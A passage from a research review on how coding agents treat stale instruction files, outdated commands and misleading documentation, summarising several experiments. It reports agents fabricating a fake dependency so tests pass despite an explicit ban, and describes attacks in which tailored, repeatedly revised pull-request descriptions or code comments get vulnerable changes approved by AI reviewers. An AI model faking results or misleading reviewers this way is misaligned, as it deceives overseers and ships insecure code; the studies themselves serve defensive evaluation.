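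Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an out-of-date conventions file is better than leaving it in place. That follows for a file in which every contested rule is wrong, as in their third condition, but real files are mostly right. Suppose that a share *s* of a file's rules is wrong and that agents obey each rule separately, as they did in the 39 trials. With the file, agents use the better form in a share 1 − *s* of decisions, and without it they do so in 0.33. The file is therefore worth keeping until

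1 − *s* < 0.33, or *s* > 0.67

so about two-thirds of its rules would have to be wrong before deletion paid off. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally costly, and one bad rule about money could outweigh several good ones about names. Correcting the wrong line is better than either option, if someone can find it.

### When the rule is right and the code is old

Agents that follow a written rule even when the existing code contradicts it are also useful. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies the case in which a team wants something new and all the existing code is the wrong model. The main test project is a small web service for managing tasks, with six endpoints (addresses to which other programs send requests), three for tasks and three for projects. The agent has to add another endpoint that retrieves a single task. It can do this in several acceptable ways.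 For example, the endpoint can return the task's ID as the number `1` or as the text `"1"`, and the hidden tests accept both.

The researchers first tested what agents do without a specific rule. When they removed all the endpoints, four agents made the same default choices in 359 of 360 runs. When all six endpoints did the opposite of the default, the agents followed the endpoints, again in 359 of 360 runs. Code can therefore strongly influence agents when no rule contradicts it. That rate is much higher than the 33% in the `STYLE.md` experiment, perhaps because the task description here told agents to follow the existing code's conventions, without saying what they were.

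The location of the code mattered too. If the three task endpoints used the less usual option and the project endpoints didn't, agents adopted that option in 347 of 360 runs. If only the three project endpoints used it, agents adopted it in 13 of 360. Agents had often seen the project endpoints. In the 45 runs that tested this for IDs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the files were in the context every time, and the agent discussed the conflict in 22 of the runs. If a team is partway through converting its code, an agent working in an unconverted part will probably copy the old style, however much of the rest is new.

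In the next experiment, Zhu and colleagues made all six endpoints contradict a target form and varied the guidance in the task description. The written rule stated the target and gave it precedence over the existing code. The code example showed the target form without a statement about priority. The second choice in the table is the response envelope, which puts the returned data inside an outer field called `data` instead of returning it directly. Each cell gives the number of runs out of 15 that passed the tests and used the target form.

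| Guidance | IDs, Sonnet 4.6 | IDs, GPT-6 Sol | Envelope, Sonnet 4.6 | Envelope, GPT-6 Sol | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 60 |
| Code example | 0 | 15 | 8 | 15 | 38 of 60 |
| Written rule | 15 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 59 of 60 |
| Both | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 60 of 60 |

GPT-6 Sol followed an example as readily as a rule, but Sonnet 4.6 never followed the example for IDs, even though it was in the task description. An agent can treat an example as one more piece of code that differs from the six in the project, whereas a rule specifies how to resolve the difference.

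Agents also followed the rule in four open-source web services written in Python, Go and TypeScript. The researchers first made sure that the relevant existing handlers returned their data directly. With no rule, none of 120 runs used the envelope. With the rule in CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, 117 of 120 runs used it and passed the tests.

### Does the file win because it arrives as an instruction?

Xu and Wu attribute their result to how the file is delivered to the model, since the instruction hierarchy ranks the file above the code. They therefore predicted that agents would follow the file even after noticing the conflict, and that a sentence favouring the code would reverse the outcome if it reached the model as an instruction. Both predictions held. Claude Code's emphatic preamble is not necessary for the result, since Codex CLI followed the file more often without one.

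However, the experiment never varied the delivery channel. In all 320 runs, the file arrived as an instruction and the code as tool output. The extra sentence changed which source had explicit precedence. Telling agents to follow the code would also reverse the outcome if they had followed the file only because it states a rule in words, while the code merely shows a practice.

The sentence also combines two requests, one to follow the code and one to report inconsistencies. Without the sentence, Claude Code reported nearly every conflict but still followed the file, so the request to follow the code probably changed its behavior. Codex CLI had hardly ever mentioned a conflict, so the request to report them may have prompted it to compare the file with the code. Testing each request separately would show how much each contributes.

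Two results from the other studies are hard to explain by delivery alone. The first involves `STYLE.md`, a filename that neither Claude Code nor Codex CLI loads by default. If the agents opened the file themselves, as the instruction to reread it suggests, it reached the model as tool output, just as the code did. The agents still followed it over the code every time. The instruction to reread it may have given it some of the task's authority, so this isn't a clean test either. Mohammadi and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the standard's authority from the effects of its written form or the order in which the agent read things.

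The second is the failed code example. It arrived in the task description, which has the user's rank, while the six endpoints arrived as tool output. If rank alone decided which source the model followed, Sonnet 4.6 should have followed the example, but for IDs it followed the endpoints in all 15 runs. The delivery explanation could still hold if an example without a rule isn't an instruction, because the hierarchy wouldn't apply to it. That seems fair, but it would mean that the form of the text matters as well as the channel.

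The experiments that varied where an instruction appeared compared only places that carry the user's authority. Zhu and colleagues put the same rule in either the task description or the instruction file, and agents followed it in 60 of 60 runs each way. Because compliance was perfect in both conditions, the results can't show whether agents are more likely to follow a rule in one place than in the other.

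*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) placed conflicting rules in different parts of an agent's input. It tested four pairs of rules on nine older models, and swapped the positions of the rules in each pair so that their content couldn't decide the result. Over 916 runs, rules in system prompts, project files and user requests tied for the highest precedence, followed by rules in tool descriptions and then those in descriptions of skills (reusable instructions for a type of task). The user's request comes last in the context but only tied for first place, so agents were not simply following the latest text. When the models were analysed separately, only six of the nine showed the full order.

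Xu and Wu cite this ordering in support of their explanation. It shows that where a rule appears affects whether agents follow it. But a tool's description is part of the agent's standing setup, while code reaches the agent as tool output, so the ranking doesn't cover the comparison between instruction files and code.

None of these four studies tested the effect of delivery directly by placing the same stale rule in AGENTS.md in some runs and in a document that the agent opens in others, with identical wording and code. If agents followed the rule much less often in the second case, delivery would explain much of the effect. For now, the evidence better supports the view that agents prefer a stated rule to the practice demonstrated in the code, and delivery as an instruction may add to this preference by an unknown amount. Moving a doubtful convention from CLAUDE.md to a design note may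 therefore not make it harmless.

### Limits of these experiments

The projects are small, and most are artificial. In the 40-project experiment, the code is perfectly consistent and contradicts the file on every choice that the feature requires. Real code is less consistent, and real instruction files are mostly correct. The comparison of rules and examples covers only two design choices in one web service, and the `STYLE.md` comparison uses a single test project.

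Each agent also worked alone from start to finish. In an ordinary session, a developer might read Claude Code's remark about `logging` and reply that the file is out of date. Although the two agents followed the file at similar rates, Codex CLI's silence would do more harm in such a session, because the developer would have no remark to reply to. Xu and Wu tested each model in only one harness, so it is unclear whether the model or the harness determines if an agent makes such a remark.

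The largest limit is that the stale rules concern conventions. Both options run, so an agent that follows a stale rule gets no error that might make it reconsider. A stale command or path usually fails when the agent tries it, and the agent may never need to try it. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* draws this contrast with its own three cases, in which the share of runs that used the outdated path ranged from nearly all to none.

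## Experiments with outdated commands, paths and procedures

When a stale line causes an error, the agent can see the error and look for the right command or folder. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues tested whether agents do this, using three outdated lines from real projects. The agents recovered and fixed nearly every bug, but the harness registered one kind of failure as a success, and no agent corrected the file.

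### Three stale lines from real projects

The researchers searched active GitHub projects for lines that had been correct until someone moved the code. The line had to ask the agent to do something, so that they could observe whether it complied. The code had to have moved rather than vanished, so that a correct version of the line existed. They studied three lines:

- **A test command.** The AGENTS.md of pyflow, a tool for analysing Python programs, gives `pytest tests/ifds` as the command for one group of tests. The maintainers moved those tests to `tests/analysis/ifds` in July 2026. They have edited the file twice since then without changing the command.
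- **A location.** The instruction files of cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models, say that the predictor interface is in `base_predictor.py`. It is now in `predictor.py`, and the old line has survived 13 edits.
- **A procedure.** The CLAUDE.md of aghub, a project written in Rust, lists the steps for adding an agent and puts the new code in a folder that has since moved to a separate package. The line has survived four edits, although a second instruction file in the project already gives the new location.

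The 22 tasks were small bugs that the projects' own tests could catch. The agent's prompt contained only a bug report, and the harness loaded the instruction file with the outdated line left in, corrected or removed. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, running in Claude Code, each attempted every task five to seven times with each version of the file, for 732 runs in total.

| | Stale line | Corrected line | Line removed |
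|---|---|---|---|
| Used the old path, pyflow command | 78 of 80 runs | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Used the old path, aghub procedure | 55 of 80 runs | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Used the old path, cog location | 0 of 84 runs | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |
| Fixed the bug, all projects | 242 of 244 runs | 240 of 244 | 242 of 244 |

Whether agents used the old path depended largely on the task. Every pyflow task ended with a test run, and the stale line described how to run the tests. Half of the aghub bug reports described only the general area of the fault, and agents given those reports went to the old folder in 39 of 40 runs. When the report named the faulty function, Haiku searched for it by name and used the old folder in only 4 of 20 runs. Sonnet still searched the old folder in 12 of 20, even though the report gave the function's current module.

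The cog tasks were a deliberate contrast. The bugs were close to the outdated path, but no task required the file it named, and agents found the right file within two calls. The zero result therefore shows that an outdated line need not distract an agent whose work doesn't involve it, but the tasks didn't test how agents would treat an outdated location they needed.

### A test command that runs no tests

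In one pyflow run where the test command failed, Sonnet had to find and fix a bug. The researchers had introduced it by reversing a condition in the code, which made one test fail.

1. Sonnet searches the code, reads a file and edits it. These three calls are the same whichever version of the line it has, and they fix the bug.
2. To check the fix, it runs the documented command. It pipes the output through `tail`, a program that prints only the last lines of a text. In simplified form, the command is `pytest tests/ifds | tail`.
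3. The test program, pytest, can't find the folder. It runs no tests, prints a message to that effect and exits with an error.
4. `tail` prints the message and exits normally. The shell, which runs the commands, reports the result of the last program in the chain, so Claude Code records a successful call.
5. Sonnet has to notice the message in the output and try again. It needs two more attempts to verify the fix.

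The corrected line reduced the checking to one call, so the whole run took four calls instead of six.

A program returns an exit code of zero if it succeeds and another number if it fails. In pytest's *Exit codes*, 4 means the command was used wrongly and 5 means pytest collected no tests. Either code would have marked the call as a failure, but the pipe replaced it with `tail`'s exit code, zero. The shell option `pipefail` would preserve the error. Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest it but did not test it.

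This is worse than a visible failure because the agent can mistake it for a passed check. When the harness marks a call as failed, that tells the agent its work still needs testing. Here the only warning was a message in the output of a call marked as successful. In 64 of the 80 pyflow runs with the stale line, at least one test call ran no tests, and Claude Code flagged none of these calls as errors. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check after the fix tested nothing. Haiku also discarded error messages in 16 of the 38 runs in which it used the old path, which removed some of the remaining evidence that no tests had run.

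In 76 of the 78 runs where agents used the old path, they then ran tests elsewhere. An empty test run does the most damage when the fix is wrong, but the bugs in this experiment were small and nearly all the fixes were right.

### Documentation debt and its interest

Programmers use the term technical debt for a shortcut or neglected repair that makes later work harder. The principal is the cost of putting it right, and the interest is the extra work it causes until then. Mehtiyev and colleagues apply the idea to stale lines, which they call documentation debt. For the pyflow command, the principal is a one-line edit. The interest for Sonnet was about two tool calls per run, so after *n* sessions that use the command, the total is

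2 × *n* extra calls

or 2,000 calls after 1,000 sessions. Suppose that finding and correcting the line takes an agent ten calls. The correction would then pay for itself after five sessions.

An outdated line matters only in sessions where an agent uses it. The pyflow command covers one group of tests, so an agent working on another part of the program may never run it. The researchers did not measure how often agents use such a line in ordinary work. They suggest that maintainers with little time first check the commands that most tasks share. An error in one of these would affect more sessions.

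The two-call figure is also less certain than the formula suggests. Sonnet's typical run took 7.8 calls with the stale command and 5.8 with the corrected one, and it used more calls with the stale command in seven of the eight tasks. The difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Haiku used slightly fewer calls with the stale command, 16.0 against 18.2, but its runs varied too much to support a conclusion. On the aghub procedure, both models needed about two extra calls when the bug report was vague and almost none when it named the function.

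The harm from a stale line builds up only if nobody corrects it, and the agents did little to prompt a correction. In all 732 runs, no agent edited an instruction file, and no final reply recommended correcting the stale line. Of the 133 runs that used an old path, only 21 ended with a reply that mentioned the mismatch. Sonnet mentioned the missing test folder in 17 of 20 runs when the bug report named the function, because it usually discovered that the folder was missing while checking its finished fix. When the bug report was vague, Sonnet discovered this earlier, while reproducing the bug, and mentioned it in none of 20 runs.

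Leaving the file alone is defensible when the user has asked only for a bug fix, since many maintainers dislike unrelated edits. Not mentioning the problem is harder to defend, because one sentence in the final reply would be enough. Sonnet 5.5 had mentioned nearly every conflict in the experiment on coding conventions. The difference may be that a convention affects the code the agent delivers, whereas a missing folder stops mattering once the agent has found another way.

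A developer who reads the full record of a session may not find the cause either. Agents mentioned the instruction file before first using the old path in only 2 of the 133 runs. The harness had loaded the file at the start, so the record contains no call to open it.

### Why deleting the line helped less than correcting it

After a stale line is deleted, the agent may still need the correct information. Without the pyflow command, Sonnet no longer made a misleading first test run, but it had to work out how to run the tests. It used 7.8 calls, the same as with the stale command and two more than with the corrected one.

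In aghub, even after the outdated line was deleted and no instruction file mentioned the old folder, agents still tried it in 20 of 80 runs, all with vague bug reports. They had guessed from the structure of the code that the core package would contain a folder called `agents`. Only correcting the line kept agents away from the old folder in every run.

Deleting the wholly wrong style guide had a clearer benefit, since the agents could still imitate the existing code. A test command is harder to do without, because the agent learns from it that a particular group of tests exists and how to run them. If a maintainer can't find the correct command, deleting the stale one is still safer than leaving it, because the agent is less likely to mistake an empty test run for a real one.

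These results come from three lines, two models from one company and one harness. The project and its bugs also changed with the type of line, so the experiment can't show that commands are generally more dangerous than procedures or locations.

### Do instruction files help at all?

Most experiments on instruction files compare agents that have a file with agents that don't, without checking whether the file is accurate. They usually measure whether the agent's code passes hidden tests, and by this measure the files make little difference to strong agents.

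Gloaguen and colleagues tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects with instruction files written by the projects' developers. The files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). The researchers also had agents write instruction files for these projects and for 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real GitHub issues. With these files, the success rate fell slightly, again within the range of chance, while costs rose by 20% to 23%.

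The files changed how the agents worked. Agents given a file ran more tests and searched more of the code. They used the package manager `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But overviews of the project's structure did not help them reach the relevant files sooner.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code and Codex on 17 tasks from three Python projects, for 288 scored runs. The agents received no instruction file, the whole file in the prompt, or a set of wiki pages that they could open as needed. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of runs with no file, 55.6% with the whole file and 55.6% with the wiki pages. Codex succeeded in 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%, in the same order. Khatri found that in the near misses the agents had mostly known the relevant facts but had made errors in design or implementation, which a better description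 of the project would not have prevented.

Khatri's experiment had so few tasks that it could have missed a substantial benefit. Khatri estimated by simulation that it would detect a true difference of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time, and that reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks. The larger study by Gloaguen and colleagues is therefore the stronger evidence that any average gain is small.

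Guidance can help a weaker agent more. Shepard and Albrecht (2026), in *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*, used a small open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and limited its context window. They had the model try to fix invented bugs in each project and revised the guidance where it failed. On SWE-bench tasks, the success rate was 25.5% without guidance, 28.3% with the initial guidance and 33.0% with the revised version. The rate rose because the model produced a testable change on more tasks. About 59% of these changes were correct with or without guidance, so the guidance seems to have helped the model navigate the project rather than write better code.

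Results on time and cost conflict. Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, had Codex recreate 124 small code changes from ten projects with and without the project's AGENTS.md. With the file, median run time fell from 99 to 70 seconds (28.6%) and median output tokens fell by 16.6%. Median total tokens, which include everything the model reads, were almost unchanged. They inspected 50 results for obvious failures but did not otherwise test whether the code was correct.

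Lulla and colleagues found savings, while Gloaguen and colleagues found higher costs. The model doesn't obviously explain the difference, because both studies tested Codex with a version of GPT-5.2. Lulla and colleagues used only changes of at most 100 lines, and on a small change, directions to the right place may save more than the extra testing adds. Neither study varied task size to test this.

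### What an unchanged success rate leaves out

In the pyflow experiment, agents fixed 79 of 80 bugs in each of three conditions, with the stale line, with the corrected line and with no line. A benchmark that recorded only success would show no difference between them. Comparing the finished code wouldn't always reveal one either, because on four of the eight tasks Sonnet produced exactly the same change in all 15 runs. On those tasks, the three conditions differed only in the work that led to the change.

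A correct line can also change how an agent works without changing its success rate. The AGENTS.md file in opshin, one of Khatri's projects, warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per run without the file and 2.44 times with it. Runs with the file were about ten minutes shorter on average, and the success rate was unchanged. This evidence is only suggestive, because Khatri noticed the pattern after the fact, on five tasks. The result is roughly the reverse of the pyflow result, because here a true statement about testing saved time.

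Hidden tests also don't measure whether a change follows the project's rules. Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, turned the contributor documentation of 12 projects into 823 automatic checks and applied them to agents working on 500 SWE-bench tasks. When the agents had to find the rules themselves, they broke 43.1% of the applicable ones. Putting the rules in a local file raised compliance by 8.75 percentage points but changed no agent's rate of solved tasks by more than two points.

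Comparing a coding agent's performance with and without an instruction file measures the combined effect of all the file's lines. Most paths in these files are correct, so the benefit from the correct lines could hide the harm from the few stale ones. To measure the harm from one stale line, an experiment has to change only that line.

### Correct rules that agents never open

The pyflow command reached the agent because Claude Code loads the instruction file automatically. A correct rule may have no effect if it is in a document that the agent has to open. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) found this with agents that install a project's software and get its tests to run.

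Matter built small projects that need a package the agent can't obtain, such as one on a password-protected private server. An honest agent would report that the setup is impossible, but an agent can also make the tests pass by writing a fake package with the same name, which Matter calls fabrication. The main experiments on documentation used the model Qwen3.5 Plus in a harness called SetupX.

Each project had a CONTRIBUTING.md, the usual guide for contributors. When the file contained only neutral text, the agent fabricated the package in all 24 runs. Matter then added a rule to the file that forbade writing a replacement and told the agent to report the problem. The agent still fabricated the package in 21 of 24 runs, and in many runs it never opened the file. In one run, it opened the file, quoted the rule and refused to write a replacement.

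Other agents neglect such documents too. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) studied projects that restrict contributions made with AI. In the 347 runs where the harness had not loaded the relevant rule, agents opened the file containing it only 12 times. Dang and colleagues gave their agents the address of the contributor documentation and told them to read it first, but in 71.1% of runs the agents never tried to fetch it.

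Matter next showed the agent CONTRIBUTING.md at the first step, so it could not miss the rule. It still fabricated the package in 9 of 12 runs. In a comparison group, the agent also saw the file, but the rule was in the prompt instead, and it fabricated the package in all 12 runs. With so few runs, chance could explain the difference between the groups. The experiment does show that putting the rule in front of the agent was not enough to stop the fabrication.

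The agent's notes show how it got around the rule. In one run with the rule in the prompt, it quoted the prohibition, acknowledged that it should report a failure, and then described the fake package as "providing the missing dependency that the project requires". In another, it used the guide's accurate account of where the package normally comes from as a reason to create the package itself.

This rule forbids the only way to make the tests pass, unlike the written conventions that agents nearly always obeyed in other experiments. An agent can follow a convention about logging and still complete its task. Yang and colleagues found a similar difference between rules. When they quoted a project's rule in AGENTS.md, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed its use of AI in 77% of runs, up from 37%. When the quoted rule banned AI contributions altogether, three of the four agents never refused the work,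 and GPT-5.5 refused in 3 of 30 runs.

Matter then built a simpler harness to test what would make agents stop. The table gives the number of runs out of 16 in which the agent fabricated a package. The policy in the third and fourth rows was a file in the repository, and the prompt told the agent not to complete a task that conflicted with it.

| What the agent had | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
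|---|---|---|
| No rule | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| General policy against cheating, and the tool | 16 | 5 |
| Policy that names fake packages, and the tool | 2 | 0 |
| Explicit ban in the prompt | 3 | 0 |
| Explicit ban in the prompt, and a tool that ends the run | 0 | 0 |

A rule in a repository file can therefore work if the prompt refers to it, its wording covers the exact behaviour, and the agent has a way to report the problem. When the prompt contained only the ban, Qwen mostly stopped fabricating packages but kept trying until it ran out of steps.

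The last combination also worked in SetupX once the agent could report a problem through a tool, like any other action, and the agent fabricated nothing in 16 runs. With the same change in a third harness, Repo2Run, 13 of 16 runs ended with passing tests and a fake package. Repo2Run reminds the agent after every step to make the tests pass. When Matter removed that reminder and used a prompt that put less emphasis on passing, the agent reported the problem in all 16 runs.

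## Tests of whether models can tell which source is wrong

To avoid being misled by a false line, an agent has to notice that the line disagrees with another source, work out which source is wrong, and act on that judgement. It can do one of these without the others. In the 40-project experiment, for example, Claude Code named nearly every conflict but still followed the outdated file. An agent can also write correct code without doing any of them if it happens to rely on the correct source.

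Earlier work looked mainly at which source a model followed. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) gave models documents that contradicted what they already knew. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. The less plausible the error, the less often models adopted it. These models could check the document only against their memory, whereas a coding agent can usually open the code. In later experiments, models often accepted a claim without checking it, even when they had the code that refuted it.

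### Faults in the documentation and faults in the code

*Measuring LLM Trust Allocation Across Conflicting Software Artifacts* (Ulfat, Sabit and Hossain, 2026) tested separately whether models notice a conflict and whether they can locate the fault. For each of 456 methods (functions that belong to a class) from 25 Java systems, a model received the code, the signature (the method's name, inputs and type of result), the Javadoc (the documentation comment above the method) and the opening lines of a test.

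The researchers then made versions with a fault in the Javadoc, a fault in the code, or a contradiction between the two. They generated the faults with prompts and inspected each one by hand. A third of the faults were obvious, a third appeared only with certain inputs, and a third concerned rare cases. The altered code had to compile, and nothing in the text marked the change.

The prompt told the models not to assume that either the Javadoc or the code was right. Each model scored the quality of every item, listed any conflicts, ranked the items by reliability and stated its confidence. The seven models were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and Grok 4 Fast.

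A model that reports conflicts everywhere will also catch the real ones. Sonnet reported a conflict in 39% of the unaltered methods, and GPT-4o in 6%. Ulfat and colleagues therefore subtracted each model's false-alarm rate from its detection rate. For GPT-5.2 and faults in the Javadoc, this gives

87.5% − 11% = 76.5 percentage points

which was the largest gain of any model. Across the seven models, the gain was 54.8 to 76.5 points for faults in the Javadoc and 14.0 to 42.5 points for faults in the code. The model that was best at noticing faulty code was therefore worse at it than any of the models were at noticing faulty documentation.

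Models may have missed some of the code faults because those faults didn't contradict the Javadoc, since a short comment doesn't cover every case. The results for the deliberate contradictions largely rule out this explanation. Two annotators had checked that these contradictions were real, and detection rates were still 21 to 43 points lower when only the code had changed than when both the code and the Javadoc had.

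Models were even worse at locating the fault. Ulfat and colleagues measured how well each model's reliability ranking matched the fault's true location, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. For faulty Javadoc, Sonnet scored 0.33 and Opus 0.30. For faulty code, no model scored above 0.10. Opus often described a contradiction correctly but listed only the Javadoc as affected.

The ranking task is partly unfair, however, because a mismatch alone often doesn't show which source is wrong, and the models couldn't look at the project's history. Low ranking scores may therefore partly reflect missing evidence. Missing evidence doesn't explain the failures to notice a contradiction, since noticing one only requires comparing the two texts.

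Six of the seven models were about as confident when they missed a contradiction as when they reported one. Only DeepSeek was much less confident when it missed one; its confidence was 0.73 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. So with most of the models, a team can't accept the confident answers and send only the doubtful ones to a person.

### Why drift is harder to notice than a bad comment

Drift produces the situation in which the models did worst, where the code has changed and a plausible comment has not. Here is an invented example:

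```java
/** Returns true if the basket contains no items. */
boolean isEmpty() {
    return items.size() == 0;
}
```

If someone changes the comment to say that the method returns true when the basket contains at least one item, the comment clashes with the name `isEmpty`, so a model can detect the fault without working through the code. If someone instead changes the code to `items.size() <= 1`, the comment still fits the name. To detect the fault, a model has to work out that a basket with one item now counts as empty.

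Ulfat and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but some of their results fit it. GPT-4o detected 76% of the obvious contradictions but only 32% of the subtle ones, which suggests it relied on surface clues. Sonnet's rate fell only from 96% to 86%. DeepSeek's rate was also fairly steady, but it missed many contradictions when only the code had changed, so subtlety can't fully explain why models miss contradictions.

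In this benchmark the altered code is wrong, while in ordinary drift the new code is usually right and the comment is out of date. A model that sees only the current text must compare code and comment the same way in both cases, so the results suggest that models are better at reviewing a badly written comment than at finding a well-written one that no longer matches the code.

Lowering the threshold for flagging a conflict catches more contradictions but also raises more false alarms. When Ulfat and colleagues counted any hint of a conflict in Opus's answers, its detection rate for contradictions rose from 78.1% to 98.5%, but the share of unaltered methods it flagged also rose, from 15.1% to 78.9%. Dedicated inconsistency detectors have the same trade-off.

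### Claims that code is safe and claims that it is not

Security review is useful for testing trust because researchers can take code with a known vulnerability (a flaw an attacker could exploit) and vary only the text around it. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) used pairs of C and C++ functions, one vulnerable and the other fixed. They gave models notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it, and asked them whether each function was safe.

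Some of the notes were false. A false assurance was a claim that a vulnerable function contained the check it lacked, and a false alarm was a claim that a check was missing from a fixed function. One false assurance cited line 12 as checking a number, but that line only returns an error code. A model could refute nearly all the false notes by reading the function. Liu and Gao compared each false note with a true note about the same operation, so that the two differed only in whether they were true.

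The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes, but 64% when given false assurances. False alarms improved its accuracy, raising the share of fixed functions it correctly judged safe from 67% to 79%. This was apparently because the model looked for the check after reading the alarm and found it.

Accuracy is a poor measure of this effect, because a model that calls nearly everything vulnerable has little room to move. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

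- assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true note)
- alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true note)

This measure was derived from four model configurations and then tested on seven new models. The average shift was +0.11 for assurances and −0.06 for alarms. The difference, calculated from the unrounded averages, was 0.16 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.24). Six of the seven models followed assurances more than alarms.

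The models might find assurances harder to refute. To refute an assurance, a model has to read all the code before the operation to show that the check is absent, whereas to refute an alarm it only has to find the check. Liu and Gao tested this by asking deepseek-chat, in a separate request, to compare each claim with the code. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. During the original reviews, it had disputed a false assurance in only 28% of its answers and a false alarm in 80%. So it could usually tell that an assurance was false but often didn't verify it during a review. Difficulty still explained some of the gap, since the model refuted all the false assurances about a function in 36 of 57 cases and all the false alarms in 48 of 57.

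The direction of a claim therefore matters as well as its truth. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) varied the stated author, the wording of the task and an earlier verdict, and concluded that such cues mainly change how readily models flag code. A general change of this kind would move verdicts by similar amounts in both directions, which is not what Liu and Gao observed. Liu and Gao's result is worrying for project documentation because READMEs and design notes mostly describe what the software has and does, which makes them more like assurances than warnings.

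### Misleading descriptions of a code change

Developers usually propose a change to a project as a pull request, with a description of what the change does and why. Automated reviewers read both the description and the code. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether a false description could get a dangerous change approved. They undid the fixes for 33 known vulnerabilities in private copies of 20 open-source projects. The reviewers were Claude Code and CodeRabbit, a commercial review service.

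With a neutral description, the reviewers rejected 29 of the 33 changes. Standard misleading phrases, such as claims of expertise, gave no lasting advantage and sometimes made the reviewer more suspicious. When the descriptions were written for the particular change and revised after each rejection, 32 of the 33 changes eventually passed. Approval held in 76% of repeat reviews by Claude Code and 66% of those by CodeRabbit.

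Four of the 32 changes had also passed with a neutral description, so the misleading text accounts for the other 28. Removing the pull request description restored the rejection in 16 of those cases. Removing the commit message and code comments as well restored it in the other 12. The reviewers could therefore recognise the problem from the code, but the misleading text led them to approve the change.

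*SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight review agents would approve code changes that reversed security fixes. Each change was presented under 15 kinds of description, with the code kept the same. Some descriptions called the change routine maintenance or a bug fix, and others appealed to outside approval or compatibility with other software. The agents could search the project before deciding, and their instructions did not mention security.

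Descriptions that relied on evidence outside the project were among the most effective at getting changes approved. The weaker agents rejected fewer than 35% of the changes when the description claimed earlier approval or a compatibility requirement. Agents more often caught claims that the change itself contradicted, such as a mention of new tests when it contained none. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 resisted much better than the others. Even so, of the changes that GLM-5 approved when the description claimed earlier approval, it rejected over 80% under other descriptions. The description evidently affected whether GLM-5 rejected code that it was able to find a reason to reject.

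The rejection rates are not estimates for ordinary reviews. Melo and colleagues kept only the 1,062 pull requests that had fooled at least one of two cheaper models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano. This selection makes those two models look worse, because both were also among the eight agents tested. All the changes were malicious, so an agent that rejected everything would have had a perfect score.

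### A study in which false comments had almost no effect

By contrast, Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, found that false comments inside the code had little effect on whether models detected vulnerabilities. Thornton wrote 100 short programs, each with one vulnerability, and tested eight models on versions with and without comments that falsely described the code as safe. Claude Opus 4.6 found 95% of the vulnerabilities without the comments and 94% with them. Across all eight models, the change in detection ranged from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of 5, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

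The experiment could have missed a small effect. By Thornton's calculation, it would almost certainly have detected a 10-point fall in a commercial model's detection rate, but a 5-point fall would not have been statistically significant. A program scored the answers by keyword, so a model that named a vulnerability while dismissing it could be counted as having found it. Thornton checked a sample and found that this was uncommon. The experiment would probably have shown an effect as large as those in the other studies.

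The choice of models doesn't explain the difference well. Weaker models were much easier to mislead in *SEVRA-BENCH*, so model strength seems to matter in some settings. But Thornton included three open models that found only 53% to 72% of the vulnerabilities without comments, and the comments didn't significantly affect them either.

The evidence that wording matters is stronger, because two studies compared fixed and adapted text on the same reviewers. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that adapted descriptions misled reviewers when standard phrases did not. Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *ALIBI*, found the same with code comments. They tested four vulnerability detectors, built on small or older models, on code that could crash because it didn't check for a missing value. A fixed comment saying that the value was present reversed 2.6% to 17.3% of the correct verdicts, depending on the detector.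 When an attacking model adapted the comments to each detector's explanations, 91.2% to 100% of the correct verdicts were reversed.

Part of that increase comes from repeated attempts. The attacking model could use ten styles of comment and revise each one up to five times, and the attack counted as successful if any one comment worked. The first comment in any single style, already tailored to the detector's reasoning, succeeded in 15% to 37% of cases. Thornton tested only fixed comments and lists the lack of adaptation as a limitation, so the null result shows only that those comments didn't work on those programs, which doesn't conflict with these findings.

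The task may also matter. Thornton's programs were typically 15 to 60 lines long, and the prompt asked the models to find vulnerabilities. The agents in *SEVRA-BENCH* had to decide whether to approve a change to a real project, with no mention of security. A model looking for a flaw in a short program may have less reason to rely on what the text says about it. None of these studies varied the task while holding the text constant, so this is a guess. Melo and colleagues didn't let an attacker revise descriptions after a rejection, so it is unclear whether their strongest agents would withstand repeated attempts.

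### Telling a model to distrust comments, or removing them

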